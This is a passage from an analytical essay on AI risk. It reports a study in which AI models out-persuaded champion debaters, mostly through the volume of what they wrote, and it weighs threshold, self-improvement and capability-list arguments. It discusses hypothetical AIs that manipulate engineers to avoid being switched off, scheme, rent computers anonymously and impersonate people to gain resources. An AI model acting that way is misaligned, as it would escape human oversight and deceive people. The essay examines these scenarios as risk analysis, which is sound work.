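| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

All the human experts had reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. They had strong incentives to try hard, since they chose the policy statements themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win a £1,000 prize. The coached debaters then spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about one point after coaching, but the change was not statistically significant.

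The fourth experiment offered each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to give some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

These AI persuaders were general-purpose language models, and several are also very good at programming. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in the study, solved 74.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. Some of the tests in that set are faulty and models may have seen some of the code in training, so the exact figure is only a rough guide. Claude Opus 4.6, a later version, was the most consistently persuasive model in the first three experiments. So Richards was wrong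 to expect an excellent programmer to be poor at influencing people, at least for this kind of influence.

However, the models' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they could write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An AI that persuades by producing facts, or apparent facts, faster than anyone can type may not have much insight into people.

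Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models a strategy, instructing them to rely on information because earlier research had found this most effective. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that in an earlier study from the AI Security Institute, models told to emphasise facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

Among participants who rated the statements again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Richards was also talking about an AI that manipulates people to avoid their control, and persuading an engineer not to switch it off is much harder than changing a stranger's opinion about policy in a paid survey.

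The study is evidence of breadth, because the same weights can both program and persuade. But premise 3 of the self-improvement argument requires transfer. The study couldn't measure transfer because it compared models with people, not with copies of the same models trained on less code. A model could have learned to program from the code in its training data and to argue from the arguments in that data, without either skill helping the other. Anthropic has concentrated on programming, but we can't infer transfer from the success of Claude Opus 4.6 either, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

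Richards was wrong that a single system wouldn't combine these skills. He may still be right that improving an AI's programming ability won't by itself improve its other skills. The results of the experiments with mathematics training varied with the model and the training run. If models' scores rise together only because developers pay to improve every skill, an AI that worked on its own programming ability could improve at programming without improving as much at other things.

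### Does versatility arrive all at once?

The threshold argument also begins with chimpanzees:

1. Human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains, except that they are three or four times as large, and they grew gradually.
2. The difference in what the two species can do is enormous.
3. So at some point, small improvements in the brain began to make an enormous practical difference.
4. The same could happen with AI, and we don't know where that point is.

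Yudkowsky and Soares defend this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of their book's supplement, and answer the title question with "Probably." They compare intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.99 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after 1,000 generations. If each produces 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion. The uranium is nearly the same in both cases, but only the second reaction can run away. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they add that nobody could have told just by looking at primates' brains which ones would one day walk on the Moon.

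The chain reaction shows that a smooth change can have a sudden effect, but we need other evidence that intelligence behaves this way, and brain size alone is a weak guide. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. That is five fourfold increases, each about as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to ours. The models improved a great deal, but no single increase made a difference like the one between chimpanzees and people.

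The human threshold may also have been cultural, since a species that gets slightly better at passing on techniques can accumulate far more of them. An AI trained on human writing starts with many of the techniques humans have accumulated, so it might never meet the same threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and suggest other pieces that AI might be missing, such as long-term memory. They also say their case for danger doesn't depend on thresholds, only on AIs getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. They see a possible threshold mainly as a reason to act early.

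*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, makes the much stronger claim that general intelligence is binary, so a system either has it or lacks it. The post attributes the resulting pessimism about alignment (making an AI pursue the goals that people intend) to Yudkowsky and Soares, among others. However, Yudkowsky and Soares write in their own supplement that generality comes in degrees.

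The post supports its claim with an analogy to Turing machines, since a computing system is either universal or it isn't. According to the post, humans are universal too, because we can understand any system given enough time and paper. The world has many levels with different rules, from particles to markets, and anything that acts in the world must be able to model any level it encounters. On this view, there is only one way to be general, so a general machine would be general in the same way we are.

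If that's right, developers can't separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. The process that invents a new branch of mathematics could also invent a deception, so nobody could build an AI that was a brilliant engineer but incapable of scheming. Safety methods tested only on systems without general intelligence would fail on the first system that had it. According to the post, general intelligence might start out weak and take time to grow, but developers would probably miss that stage because older, specialised routines would still control most of what the system did. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, by the same author, adds that almost every human has the property but has limited computing power to run it on, and that there's no reason to expect AI to stall at our level.

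The analogy with Turing machines counts against this conclusion, because a computer needs very little to be universal. A commenter on the post pointed out that if intelligence has a similarly low threshold, AI may have crossed it decades ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the 1990s. Progress since then would have been gradual, and we could learn about powerful systems by studying weaker ones.

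The same commenter asked what we would expect to see if there were no threshold. The post's author answered that animals' minds would be more varied and the world harder to understand. We would watch octopuses carry out successful plans and never work out why they succeeded. In fact we always seem able to work it out, but we would also expect this if intelligence came in degrees and humans had far more of it than octopuses. If there were processes that no human could understand, we might not notice them, or might attribute them to chance.

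The post also treats *g* as a sign of how much computing power a person's general-intelligence algorithm has. But the research on human test scores shows that a strong *g* doesn't require a single mechanism.

Testing the binary theory on language models is difficult. The post suggests that they contain a huge tree of learned routines with blanks to fill in. For example, a model can solve an equation containing the made-up variable "vulpnftj", given its value, because it has a routine that accepts any variable name. On this account, models are extremely broad but can't create new routines for themselves. In 2023, the post described their ideas as stale and found no scientific breakthroughs among them. Models have since solved new olympiad problems and learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people typically need.

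Even this wouldn't refute the theory, because its author argues that a new game may be a blend of old ones. The post's example of a definitive test is inventing a new field of science on the spot, and its author expects any AI that could pass to be strong enough to defeat humanity. If so, we couldn't safely confirm the theory. It could still be true, but this leaves the author with little evidence for being confident in it.

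### Arguments that need only a list of capabilities

*AI Safety 101*, a textbook chapter, prefers to discuss risk in terms of capabilities instead of intelligence, and to measure them on a continuous scale. An essay on Nintil makes this kind of argument while granting sceptics a great deal. It assumes that AI can't greatly improve itself, invent exotic technology, or manipulate people better than the most skilled human con artist. It then gives the AI three advantages over people: speed, memory and better planning.

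The AI Nintil describes needs the right mix of abilities to compete with people over resources, but it doesn't need to be able to write poetry or make bagels. Similarly, one army can defeat another without being better in every respect. What the AI could do also depends on its setting. It could do almost nothing in seventeenth-century London, but today it could rent computers anonymously and impersonate people online.

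Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit this argument well. The AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters, mainly because they could produce so much information so quickly. Speed, one of Nintil's three advantages, was therefore enough to make them better than experts at a task that seems to require social skill.

The arguments differ in how much they take from the human case.

| Argument | What it takes from humans | What else must be true |
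|---|---|---|
| A versatile machine is possible | Humans are versatile, and brains are physical systems | Machines can process information as brains do |
| Self-improvement raises every ability | Many human abilities improved together | Gains in programming carry over to other fields |
| Versatility arrives suddenly | A small change in the brain had enormous effects | AI has a similar threshold ahead of it |
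| AI research speeds itself up (Shah) | Nothing | Extra copies outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas |
| A dangerous mix of abilities (Nintil) | Nothing | A system has those abilities, access to resources and a harmful goal |

Only the arguments in the first three rows depend on the biological comparison, and the first depends on it much less than the other two. Someone unconvinced that AI has anything like human general intelligence therefore still has to answer the arguments in the last two rows.

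Nintil's argument is also limited because it assumes that the AI has a harmful goal and that all safety measures have failed. The essay makes these assumptions to isolate the question of whether such an AI could win. Other writers have to argue separately that an AI would have a harmful goal, and human intelligence is a poor guide to what an AI's goals would be. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero learns to win at chess with one reward and could learn to lose on purpose with another. If engineers copied the way the brain learns but left out our innate drives, the result might be as versatile as a person without caring about anyone. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows which drives would reliably prevent that.

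Whether the abilities have to be in one system depends on whether a person or an AI is using them. A criminal could combine one AI that finds security flaws with another that writes convincing messages, and neither would have to be general. For an AI to pursue a harmful goal by itself, some part of it has to choose the goal and combine the abilities, though it could get most of them from other programs, as Byrnes describes.

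Some arguments about AI risk rely on a list of capabilities, such as persuasion, hacking and planning. Testers can measure each of these separately without any theory of intelligence, but they may not think to test the ability that turns out to matter. To predict how an AI will do on an untested task, we need to know whether its known abilities have a common source, which is the question in step 2.
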